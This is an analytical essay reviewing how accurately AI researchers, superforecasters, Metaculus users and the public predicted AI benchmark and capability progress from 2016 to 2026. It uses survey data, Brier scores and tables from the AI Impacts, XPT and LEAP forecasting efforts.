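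| Write a high-grade school history essay | 2026 | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Imitate a particular singer's new song | 2027 | 2026 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
| Write a US Top 40 song | 2027 | 2026 | 2029 | Not by 2023 |
| Write a bestselling novel or story | 2049 | 2046 | 2032 | Not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as shop staff | 2022 | 2021–22 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | 2019 | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |

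Alexander judged the 2016 forecasts astonishingly good. By his count, the researchers were too early on six milestones, too late on six, and exactly right on the date for history essays.

The essay forecast is less impressive than it looks, because only 42 of the 352 researchers answered that question and the estimate that combines both forms was three years too late. The errors were evenly balanced overall but differed by type of task. AI managed every task in the table that involves writing text or code one to four years before the combined estimate, except the bestseller, which the researchers didn't expect until 2049. They were too optimistic mainly about games and robots.

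Even so, the researchers expected most of these abilities within about ten years, so the field had some idea they were coming. A bigger gap in the survey is that it treated each task separately. Alexander's judges decided that ChatGPT alone met five of the milestones, but nobody had asked the researchers whether a single system might do that.

Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, gave the researchers' median forecasts a Brier score of 0.19, or 0.21 in another version of the analysis. He judged that AI had achieved ten of the 32 tasks by February 2023, compared with the roughly nine implied by the researchers' answers. Multiplying or dividing all their waiting times by 1.5 would have worsened the score to 0.26 or 0.27.

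Someone who gave every task a 31% chance would have scored 0.21. A forecaster who knew how many tasks AI would achieve, but not which ones, could therefore have done about as well as the researchers. Nobody knew that number in 2016, and the researchers deserve credit for getting it nearly right. They also had some idea of which tasks were easier, since the score worsened to 0.31 when Levermore shuffled their forecasts randomly among the tasks. He did this only once, though, and he was unsure which tasks AI had achieved and thought the true number could be anywhere from seven to 15.

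### AI researchers in mid-2022

AI Impacts repeated the survey just before ChatGPT appeared. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) received responses from 738 researchers between 12 June and 3 August. Forecasting should have been much easier for them than for the 2016 group, because some of the tasks were only months from being achieved and others already had been.

The researchers did far worse. Alexander counted nine milestones that AI had met by 2023, and the median forecast was too late for all of them. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. The AI system Pluribus had beaten leading poker players in 2019, but the median forecast for that milestone was 2027. ChatGPT met five of the milestones less than four months after the forecasts were made, but the median forecasts for those five ranged from four to ten years.

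Researchers may have assumed that a survey wouldn't include tasks AI could already do, and so read those tasks as harder than they were. This can't explain the errors about ChatGPT's milestones, which no AI had publicly met when the survey closed. Lenient grading may explain some of them. Early versions of ChatGPT often made up facts, so a stricter judge might not have agreed that it answered factual questions better than an expert with internet access. Alexander's grades are also somewhat inconsistent, because he counts speech transcription and making video from a new angle as achieved in his table for 2016 but not in his table for 2022.

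Alexander suspects that respondents choose a waiting time that sounds right for a task's difficulty, whatever the current year. If so, researchers who said "six years" in 2016 would say it again in 2022, and their forecast would move from 2022 to 2028. If they held a fixed view of when the task would become feasible, the date would not change. The median date slipped by three years over the six years between surveys, halfway between these two patterns.

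Many of the medians are suspiciously round. In 2016, 15 of the 32 were exactly ten years away, and in 2022, 16 were exactly five years away. This suggests that many respondents were guessing, and that luck played some part in the 2016 successes. But the most common waiting time had halved, so the researchers knew that AI was improving. For eight of the tasks, the forecast moved from 2026 to 2027.

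The AI Impacts respondents' main failure was not knowing what the best systems could already do. Machine learning is a large field, and someone who builds vision systems for factories has little reason to follow poker programs or language models. A survey of people who trained large language models might have found much better forecasts, but AI Impacts selected respondents by where they had published rather than what they worked on.

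Researchers had begun to revise some forecasts before 2022. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) surveyed AI researchers in late 2019, who predicted earlier dates for several near-term milestones than respondents had in a 2016 survey. AI Impacts warns that part of the change may be due to wording, because Zhang and colleagues reworded many of the questions.

The next AI Impacts survey, in autumn 2023, gives a rough measure of how much ChatGPT and other new models surprised researchers. If researchers had fully expected these models, the average forecast date should barely have changed. Grace and colleagues found that the dates for the 32 tasks moved one year earlier on average, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later. Because a year had also passed between the surveys, the average time remaining until the forecast dates fell by about two years.

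Forecasts of human-level AI changed much more. Between 2016 and 2022, the date by which researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task moved by only one year, from 2061 to 2060. In the 2023 survey, it moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. Seeing ChatGPT may have changed researchers' general sense of how fast AI was advancing more than their views on any particular task. Estimates of such a distant date are also less certain, so they shift more easily.

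### Forecasters before ChatGPT

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, ran a contest in 2021 that tested forecasters more precisely. Working with the forecasting company Hypermind, he offered prizes for predicting the best scores AI systems would reach on several benchmarks by 30 June 2022. He published the results in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022).

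| Benchmark | Forecast for mid-2022 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions) | 57.1% | 67.5% |

The forecasters were predicting less than a year ahead, knew the existing scores and, unlike the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys, had money at stake. They still greatly underestimated progress on MATH. But they overestimated progress on another benchmark in the contest, which tests whether image classifiers resist deliberate tampering, so they weren't cautious about everything.

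The forecasters look slightly unlucky on MATH. Google researchers announced Minerva, which scored 50.3%, on almost the last day of the contest. The best published score until then was 6.9%, so the forecasters would have seemed a little too optimistic if the contest had closed a week earlier. But they had also given a range of possible scores, and 50% was far above what they thought likely.

Steinhardt wrote that the forecasters had expected faster progress than he had, and that he probably expected faster progress than most machine learning researchers. He had not polled other researchers, but if his impression of them was right, knowledge of the field didn't help much in predicting progress.

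Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast thousands of events and receive scores for accuracy, offers a longer record. Alexander traced its forecasts of when an AI system would be able to pass the SAT (a US college admissions test), interpret ambiguous sentences, play video games and pass for human in conversation. The predicted date began at 2055 and fell to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3, an earlier language model, in 2020. Forecasters then raised it by about 15 years for no obvious reason. It dropped again in April 2022, when Google described a larger language model called PaLM, and barely moved when ChatGPT appeared.

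Metaculus forecasters had therefore revised their expectations about seven months before the public noticed. One of them commented that Google could now turn money into better models almost automatically, without waiting for a theoretical breakthrough. The revision is some of the best evidence that a sizeable group understood the direction of progress before ChatGPT, though it doesn't show that they foresaw ChatGPT itself. A forecaster might have been astonished by the chatbot's popularity but had no reason to change a forecast about its abilities.

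The swings also make it hard to give the forecasters much credit for the timing. If they were right in 2022, their earliest forecasts were off by about 25 years. A reader who checked the site in 2021, after the forecast had moved back to a later date, would have expected slow progress.

In FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which closed in October 2022, superforecasters and AI experts made much more detailed predictions, but most were about later years.

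### The public before ChatGPT

Alexander writes that before 2022 most people thought human-level AI would take centuries or never arrive, but surveys from the time found nearly the opposite.

In June 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults for *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). The median respondent gave a 54% chance that, by 2028, machines would be able to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical human. The AI researchers surveyed in 2016 had given human-level AI a 10% chance by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2061.

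The two surveys defined human-level AI differently, but this probably explains little of the gap. The researchers' definition was more demanding because it covered every task and required machines to be cheaper as well as better. In the 2019 survey by Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, AI researchers considered a definition much like the public's and still gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2060.

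Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, found the same pattern in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017). The median AI expert gave human-level AI a 50% chance by 2061 and the median robotics expert by 2065, as Grace and colleagues also report. The median non-expert said 2039. The non-experts were readers of an online article about a poker-playing AI, so they were probably more interested in AI than most people. Zhang and Dafoe's sample is better evidence about the public, and its respondents leaned even further toward early dates.

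Pew's surveys from 2021 and 2022 can't show whether people anticipated the surge, because Pew repeatedly asked whether they felt excited or concerned about AI, not when AI would reach a given level.

The public's early dates seem to be the opposite of the pattern in FRI's recent surveys, where the public usually expects less from AI than experts do. Experts have moved their dates earlier since 2022, which would narrow or reverse the old gap even if the public's views hadn't changed. Using chatbots may also have lowered some people's expectations by showing them the mistakes chatbots make.

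A simpler possibility is that the public expects dramatic events sooner than experts do, but modest, measurable ones later. In Pew's 2024 survey, for example, a larger share of the public than of experts thought AI would probably "think on its own" within 20 years. If so, the apparent reversal may only reflect a change in what researchers asked. A survey could test this by asking the same people both Zhang and Dafoe's question and one about a specific software task.

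The public's answers don't show that people foresaw the surge. Someone could believe in 2018 that machines would probably match humans by 2028 while expecting household robots and no useful chatbots. If machines do reach that level by the end of 2028, the public's 54% forecast will score far better than the researchers', but it will still be unclear whether people had noticed something that researchers missed or had taken their expectations from films and headlines.

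### People who expected scaling to work

The idea behind the surge was scaling, which means improving AI models by training them with more computing power and data. Many researchers had long regarded these ingredients as important. In 2012 and 2013, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) asked 170 people which approaches might contribute most to human-level AI, letting them choose as many as they liked. About 40% chose neural networks, 37% faster hardware and 36% large datasets. Cognitive science was the most common choice, at 48%. A large minority had therefore picked the right ingredients a decade early, but their choices did not predict what those ingredients would produce or when.

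By mid-2022, researchers believed more strongly that cheaper computing was driving AI progress. AI Impacts asked them to imagine that the cost of computing had recently fallen by a factor of five instead of 20, and the median answer was that AI would have made 60% less progress. They estimated that halving researchers' effort would have reduced progress by only 25%. Although they understood why AI had improved, researchers in the same survey did not foresee what it would soon be able to do, and predicted that good history essays were three years away.

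In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then at the charitable foundation Open Philanthropy, turned the belief in scaling into an explicit model. She estimated the computing power needed to train an AI system as capable as a human brain, then projected when falling prices and growing budgets would make it affordable. Her median date for AI that could do everything humans can was 2052. In 2022, she moved it to 2040, partly because the GPT models had impressed her more than she expected.

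Some individuals made bolder forecasts. In April 2022, when Metaculus's predicted date moved earlier, one of its top 100 forecasters complained that the group had been badly out of line with progress, and expected such a system in the mid-to-late 2020s. That forecast was dated and fairly specific, but with thousands of users on the site, someone was likely to hold almost any view.

Daniel Kokotajlo's essay "What 2026 looks like", published in August 2021, comes closest to a forecast of the surge itself. He made his predictions year by year, which makes them hard to reinterpret. He expected newer models to make GPT-3 obsolete in 2022 and the public to become excited in 2023 about AI that seemed to have common sense. In Asterisk's interview *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), the interviewer called the predictions "frighteningly accurate".

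Kokotajlo was roughly right about the improvement in language models and the date of the excitement, but less exact about the product. In his account, people in 2023 thought AI assistants would arrive soon, but the age of the assistant began only in 2026. He had in mind assistants that could act on a user's behalf, so 2026 may not be far wrong for those. But a much simpler chatbot, released 15 months after he published the essay, was enough to attract a mass audience.

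## Forecasts of AI test results made in 2022 and scored in 2025

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) made their last forecasts in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By mid-2025, AI systems had done better on four well-known tests than the participants expected. On average, superforecasters had given these results a 9.7% chance and AI experts a 24.6% chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

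The experts predicted the AI test results more accurately than the superforecasters did, but both groups badly underestimated the results. Across all the tournament questions that FRI could score by 2025, most of which were not about AI, the two groups were about equally accurate.

### How the tournament worked

FRI ran the XPT from June to October 2022 to study threats to humanity, including nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and AI. The 169 participants included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. FRI's breakdown of the experts by field also adds up to 80, with 32 specialists in AI, 15 in long-run risks generally, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear risks and nine in climate. Bridget Williams, who wrote up some of the other results with FRI, gives the same number of experts. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reverses the two figures, giving 80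 superforecasters and 89 experts.

These experts were not a typical sample of their professions. FRI recruited them partly through organisations that work on existential risk, and about 42% had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out.

The tournament had four stages. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first forecast alone, then joined teams made up of only superforecasters or only experts. Later, superforecasters and experts exchanged arguments. Each team wrote a shared document that gave its best argument for its median forecast, the case for higher and lower numbers, and the main points of disagreement. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

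FRI offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. Outcomes in 2100 will be known too late to award prizes, so for distant questions FRI used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. FRI also rewarded written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither specialists nor superforecasters had materially changed the other group's views. The hope had been to combine the specialists' knowledge and the superforecasters' judgement into one set of good forecasts. Participants agreed more about near-term AI milestones than about the risks from AI, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*.

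### Four results that beat the forecasts

Three of the four AI tests were benchmarks. MATH (competition mathematics) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions) had also featured in Jacob Steinhardt's 2021 contest. QuALITY tests comprehension of passages several thousand words long, using multiple-choice questions that are hard to answer by skimming. The fourth test was the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest in which some of the world's best school-age mathematicians attempt six problems over two days.

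The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome. The Brier scores are calculated from those probabilities and treat each result as a yes-or-no event.

| Result | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' Brier score | Experts' Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 0.823 | 0.618 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 0.861 | 0.563 |
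| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 0.638 | 0.319 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 0.955 | 0.835 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 0.819 | 0.584 |

For the benchmarks, each percentage is presumably the chance that AI would score at least as high as it did, because the chance of any exact score would be tiny.

The experts gave each of the four results at least twice the probability that the superforecasters did, but both groups' Brier scores were worse on every result than the 0.25 they would have received for answering 50%. The comparison favors the 50% answer because all four results occurred, but it shows how far off both groups were.

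Google announced Minerva's record score on the MATH benchmark in the month the tournament opened, so participants had some warning. The superforecasters' larger errors are also consistent with results from the second year of Steinhardt's contest. Sarma and colleagues report that machine learning researchers became better calibrated that year, but superforecasters still expected too little progress.

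### The Olympiad forecast

FRI asked participants to predict the year in which AI would win an Olympiad gold medal, which here means performing well enough to earn a human contestant gold. AI systems did this in July 2025.

The superforecasters' answers implied a 2.3% chance that it would happen by 2025. Their Brier score was therefore (0.023 − 1)², or about 0.955, close to the worst possible score of 1. The experts' forecast of 8.6% gave them a score of (0.086 − 1)², or about 0.835.

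If AI had not won gold by the end of 2025, the superforecasters would have had a Brier score of 0.0005 and the experts 0.007, both excellent and nearly the same. By forecasting a higher chance, the experts risked a slightly worse score for a small chance of a clearly better one. Their forecast had the better expected Brier score if the true chance of gold was above about 5.5%, the midpoint between the two forecasts. One medal can't establish the true chance, because events with a 2.3% chance happen about once in 43 tries.

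The two forecasts differ more in betting odds than in Brier score. A $1 bet on gold by 2025 would have won about $42 at odds matching the superforecasters' forecast and about $11 at odds matching the experts'. Two AI researchers had made a public bet on this milestone, though at different odds.

The Olympiad question may also make forecasters look more cautious than they were in general, because a question about when something will happen can resolve early only if the event comes early. The tournament also asked when AI would write a *New York Times* bestseller. A participant who expected one by 2024 was too optimistic, but the question stays open until such a book appears. The first date questions to resolve will therefore tend to be the ones where progress was faster than people expected. Questions about the best score on a fixed date don't have this problem, because they resolve however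 fast progress is.

### A near tie across all the questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. They covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture as well as AI. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference was not statistically significant.

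The experts did better on AI but only tied overall, so they must have done worse on other subjects, including climate technology.

| Outcome in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

Both groups were too optimistic about carbon capture. The experts forecast 60 times the actual amount, and the superforecasters forecast 32 times.

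In both AI and climate technology, the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. The specialists' forecasts were closer on AI, which progressed faster than either group expected, while the superforecasters' were closer on climate technology, which progressed more slowly. The AI experts may have understood something about their field that the superforecasters missed. Or people who work on a technology may tend to expect fast progress, which makes their forecasts more accurate whenever progress is fast. AI questions where progress turned out to be slow would help distinguish these explanations, but these four tests included none.

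Forecasters don't always underestimate AI progress. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed a different set of AI questions that Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019 and found no overall tendency to expect too much or too little progress. A larger and more varied set of XPT questions might have made both groups look better.

### How much the four results can prove

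A participant could have been right about all four AI results just by expecting language models to keep improving, so the results are not independent tests.

If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply roughly a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' roughly 1 in 500. The outcome would then be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI progress better.

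At the other extreme, if an AI system good enough to win Olympiad gold by 2025 was certain to come with the three benchmark results, the chance of all four would equal the chance of gold, which was 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts. The experts' probability for the combined outcome would then be less than four times the superforecasters'. The truth is probably between these extremes, since someone can build a system that is good at mathematics without making it much better at reading.

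The number of AI specialists who answered these questions may also have been small. Hadshar reports that only five answered a question about when AGI would exist and nine answered one about a less demanding kind of advanced AI, while around 30 superforecasters answered each. If the numbers were similar for the four tests, the experts' median could have depended on which two or three specialists stayed to the end.

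Even a real advantage on these tests would be weak evidence of general forecasting skill. Someone can be right about language models because they follow the research closely, and still forecast elections or energy prices poorly. The near tie across all 38 questions is better evidence, because those questions covered several unrelated subjects.

### The educated public

During the tournament, FRI also surveyed college graduates, mostly from the UK and the United States. Williams says the survey included only some of the tournament's questions and did not collect explanations.

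The Forecasting Research Institute found that its educated public sample scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median tournament participant. The typical graduate would rank about 97th in accuracy among 100 participants.

FRI's published summary combines all subjects in this figure and gives no separate AI score for the public, so the graduates' accuracy on AI is unknown. It could be much better than their overall score, or worse than everyone else's accuracy on AI. American adults surveyed in 2018 expected human-level AI decades sooner than researchers did, and people with such high expectations might have forecast the four test results well without knowing anything about the tests.

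The 1.82 figure reflects effort as well as judgement. Tournament participants could research each question for hours and hear their teammates' objections, whereas the graduates filled in a survey. Some of the graduates' answers look hasty. Their median forecasts were that humanity would go extinct in 2500 and that 9 billion more people would be born before then. At the current rate of about 130 million births a year, 9 billion births would take about 70 years. These medians come from separate questions, so perhaps nobody gave both answers, but a group that had compared them would probably have noticed the mismatch.

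The survey included only college graduates, so it doesn't measure how people without degrees would have done. Its results also aren't directly comparable with those of LEAP's public sample, which FRI recruited differently.

### Why simple rules beat most people

The tournament's individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple baselines, one assuming no change and the other assuming that the existing trend would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, and others were about quantities that change slowly.

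The no-change rule scores very well on unlikely events until one occurs. If a forecaster correctly gives each of 20 unrelated disasters a 5% chance and the rule gives each a 0% chance, there is about a 36% chance that none will happen. The rule will then have a perfect Brier score of 0, and the forecaster will average 0.0025. If one disaster happens, the forecaster will average 0.0475 and the rule 0.05. The forecaster will score better in the long run, but the rule will score better over a few years without disasters. Losing to the rule over 38 questions therefore doesn't show that participants were wrong to worry about rare events.

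Participants' errors are harder to excuse for quantities that change slowly. They expected a great deal of direct air capture by 2024, but a forecast of almost none would have been far more accurate.

On the AI tests, a no-change forecast would have been even less accurate than the participants' forecasts, assuming the participants expected at least some progress. Trend extrapolation is harder to judge, because the record on MATH had just risen more than sevenfold in a single announcement and the trend line would depend heavily on whether it included that jump. The rules' success across the whole tournament is therefore no reason to prefer them for forecasting AI results.

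### Why the median did better

The median of participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 84th. FRI found weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat trend extrapolation. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) also reports that combining forecasts improved accuracy in earlier tournaments, for both superforecasters and regular forecasters.

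Taking the median helps when some people guess too high and others too low. Say five people predict that a benchmark score will be 10%, 20%, 30%, 50% and 90%, and the actual score is 40%. Their errors average 24 percentage points, but the median forecast of 30% misses by only 10.

If the actual score is 95%, everybody has guessed too low. The individual errors now average 55 points, while the median is off by 65. Taking the median didn't correct the shared error, and it ignored the one guess that was nearly right. The XPT's AI forecasts look more like this second case, since both groups underestimated progress on all four tests.

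Discussion could make shared mistakes more common. Between the start and end of the tournament, the spread of superforecasters' median dates for advanced AI shrank by 38%, according to Hadshar. This was an improvement if they had persuaded one another with good evidence, but if they had mostly moved towards their teammates' views, the group became more confident without becoming more accurate, and taking the median would help less than before. The spread among AI specialists grew by 35% over the same period, but only nine of them answered, so one or two people could have caused most of the increase.

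### Short-run accuracy and views about the long run

FRI had hoped that accuracy on near-term questions would help show whose long-term forecasts to trust. It compared participants' scores on the resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

The experts saw more danger from AI than the superforecasters did, and they also gave higher probabilities to the four test results. Correctly predicting a result such as Olympiad gold doesn't show that they are right about the danger, because whether AI will threaten humanity also depends on how people build, use and control it.

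The lack of a correlation doesn't show that everyone's long-run views are equally good. Only 38 questions had resolved, so luck played a large part in each person's score and would hide a modest relationship. The near-term questions may also have been poor at separating people who disagreed about the future. Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. If two people make similar forecasts for 2024 but very different ones for 2100, the 2024 results can't show which of them is right about 2100.

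Narayanan and Kapoor argue in Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base policy on such long-run estimates, because they do not come from any validated method. They do not object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises LEAP. XPT results so far have not shown a strong link between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their long-run views. Such a link would have given Narayanan and Kapoor's opponents one way to decide which estimates to take seriously.

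Participants' long-run views were also hard to determine. In the tournament, the superforecasters' median date for advanced AI was 2060, with advanced AI defined as a single system that could, among other things, pass for human in a two-hour interrogation and solve interview-level programming problems. In a survey after the tournament, they gave only a 13% chance that AGI would exist by 2070. The survey defined AGI as AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour fully, or to change the economy just as much, so the two answers don't necessarily conflict. But superforecasters' answers within the survey were more clearly inconsistent. About 26% gave AGI at least an even chance by 2070, yet 38% agreed that it would arrive within 50 years, which is only two years later.

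The next large set of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI experts 9%, although the experts' figure comes from only five people. If Bostrom does affirm it, their Brier scores will be about 0.98 and 0.83, close to the Olympiad result. If he doesn't, the superforecasters' score will be better by less than 0.01.

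## How forecasts made in 2025 and 2026 are turning out

LEAP's forecasts are much more recent than the XPT's, but some of their deadlines have already passed. In mid-2025, the median expert forecast that AI would solve 75% of FrontierMath's problems by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public forecast 50%. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that AI had reached 94% by September 2026.

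The FrontierMath question is about the highest score reached by a given date. Because that record can't fall, any median forecast below 94% is already too low, even though the 2030 deadline is years away. A forecast of when something will happen is harder to prove wrong, because it can look much too late for years before the outcome is known.

The table gives each group's median forecast on LEAP's main capability questions.

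| Question | Starting value | Experts | Superforecasters | Public | Latest result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | 19% | 31% | Similar to experts | 27% | 40% | Deadline passed, all too low |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2027 | 19% | 55% | Similar to experts | 38% | 94% | Open, but all already too low |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2030 | 19% | 75% | Similar to experts | 50% | 94% | Open, but all already too low |
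| Chance that AI helps solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030 | None solved | 20% | Similar to experts | Similar to experts | Unverified claim | Open |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score, end of 2026 | 7% | 14% | Under 23% | Under 23% | At least 33% | Already too low |
| Longest task at 80% success, end of 2026 | 1.5 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours | 3.1 hours | Open, but public already too low |
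| Year of eight-hour tasks at 80% success | 1.5 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 | 3.1 hours | Open |
| Year AI beats superforecasters on ForecastBench | AI behind | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 | Likely parity | Open |

FRI does not appear to have published accuracy scores by group for LEAP. Todd, who is on the panel, concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated recent progress most, and that experts also underestimated it, but by less. The table supports him on the public but not on superforecasters. Superforecasters predicted much the same FrontierMath scores as experts, a slightly longer task length for 2026, and earlier dates for eight-hour tasks and AI forecasting. Todd argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so he has a position to defend, though he also marks about half of his own forecasts from that time as too slow.

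### FrontierMath

FRI asked about Tiers 1 to 3 of the benchmark, which range from problems near mathematical Olympiad level to ones that need a specialist. Murphy and colleagues give the median respondent's low, middle and high estimates.

| End of year | Experts | Public | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 23%, 31%, 41% | 20%, 27%, 35% | 40% |
| 2027 | 38%, 55%, 70% | 28%, 38%, 50% | 94% so far |
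| 2030 | 52%, 75%, 93% | 36%, 50%, 65% | 94% so far |

AI reached 40% by the end of 2025, which was just inside the experts' range and above the public's. On a quantile score like LEAP's, where lower is better, each point by which an estimate falls short adds 0.25 to the score for the low estimate, 0.5 for the middle one and 0.75 for the high one. Each point by which the high estimate overshoots adds 0.25. The experts' three estimates for 2025 score about 9 in total and the public's about 15. Someone who expected no change and answered 19% for all three estimates would have scored 31.5.

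A simple trend line would have scored as well as the experts. The record rose from 1% in June 2024 to 19% in April 2025, or about 1.8 points a month. At that pace, it would reach 34% at the end of 2025, and answering 34% three times also scores 9. The same trend reaches almost 80% by the end of 2027, far above the experts' median estimate of 55%. The median expert was therefore predicting a slowdown, but progress sped up.

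The median expert gave a one-in-four chance that AI would score above 93% by the end of 2030. AI reached 94% more than four years before that date.

Panellists with low forecasts wrote that the fastest progress was over, that good mathematical training data was scarce, or that AI companies had little reason to care about the benchmark. One mathematician doubted that language models would ever excel at complex mathematics. Panellists with high forecasts pointed out that AI usually masters a benchmark within a few years, as it did on MATH, where the best score rose from 7% in 2021 to 90% in 2024. The history of other benchmarks was the better guide, which supports using base rates if forecasters choose the right ones.

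In early 2025, Todd couldn't tell whether AI would keep up its faster pace since 2024 or return to the older one, so he often forecast something in between. He blames part of his error on this. He also failed to appreciate that going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can be as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. If so, steady improvement looks slow while scores are low and then suddenly fast.

### A Millennium Prize Problem

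FrontierMath's problems have known answers, and many forecasters doubted that solving them would lead to new mathematics. In its second wave, LEAP asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The median expert said 10% by 2027 and 20% by 2030. The other groups gave similar answers, but experts disagreed widely among themselves. For 2030, a quarter gave at least 50% and another quarter gave 10% or less.

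In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the problems, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Nobody has formally validated the result yet, and Todd warns that validation could take several years.

The question is therefore still open, and a correct proof might not settle it quickly. The prize rules require a wait of at least two years after a solution is published, and in the only case so far the wait was more than seven years. If FRI's decision depends on the prize, a proof published in September 2026 could count for the 2030 deadline but not for 2027. Many respondents with low forecasts mentioned this delay, so their forecasts partly reflect how long they expect mathematicians to take to check a proof.

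If FRI counts the proof for 2030, the median expert, who said 20%, will have a Brier score of 0.64. An expert who said 50% will score 0.25, and one who said 10% will score 0.81. If the proof fails and no other succeeds in time, they will score 0.04, 0.25 and 0.01, respectively.

In their arguments, the panellists relied heavily on the opinions of people they trusted. Many of those with high forecasts cited Demis Hassabis, who said in January 2025 that Google DeepMind and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes, and might finish within a year or a year and a half. One expert with a low forecast cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which set the problems. The president had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about them. If OpenAI's proof stands, the optimists were nearly right about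 the date but wrong about which company would find the solution.

Some other forecasts would look much worse. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved problem of this kind. Todd gave a 7% chance of it happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive, was one of the few people to predict such progress. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies' claims, dismissed Schmidt's July 2025 forecast as "pure fantasy".

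### Hard programming problems

In November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked for the best score AI would achieve on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming tasks. The median expert forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 33%, according to FRI, which announced that the question would resolve at 33% or higher even if AI does worse on later sets of problems.

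A reader of FRI's post objected that the hard section had only 15 problems, so a score of 33% means five correct answers. When FRI asked the question, the four leading models had each solved one problem, for a combined total of three different problems. By this count, GPT-5.2 solved only two more problems than those models had together.

The objection is a good reason not to read the result as a fivefold jump in ability, since a model that could solve such problems 20% of the time would get at least five out of 15 about one time in six. But the forecast was still too low, because experts were predicting the best recorded score, and 14% of 15 problems is about two. When many models take a short test and only the highest score counts, luck raises the record, and forecasters could have allowed for that.

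Todd gives a higher figure than FRI for the end of 2025. His 53% would be eight of the 15 problems if he is using the same set. Both figures are well above the median forecast for 2026. The difference matters more for 2030, because a final score of 33% would match the experts' median, while 53% would already exceed it. At least a quarter of superforecasters expected 60% or more by 2030.

Forecasters also overestimated progress on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the best score started at 72%, and forecasters predicted it would reach about 90%. They reasoned that AI companies were working hard to raise their scores and that benchmark scores at this stage tend to approach the maximum quickly. The actual result was about 80%. Much the same arguments proved right about FrontierMath, so they hold for some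 benchmarks but not others.

### METR's time horizon

In spring 2026, all three groups expected the longest task that AI could complete 80% of the time to grow from 1.5 hours to between 3 and 3.5 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes by 8 May.

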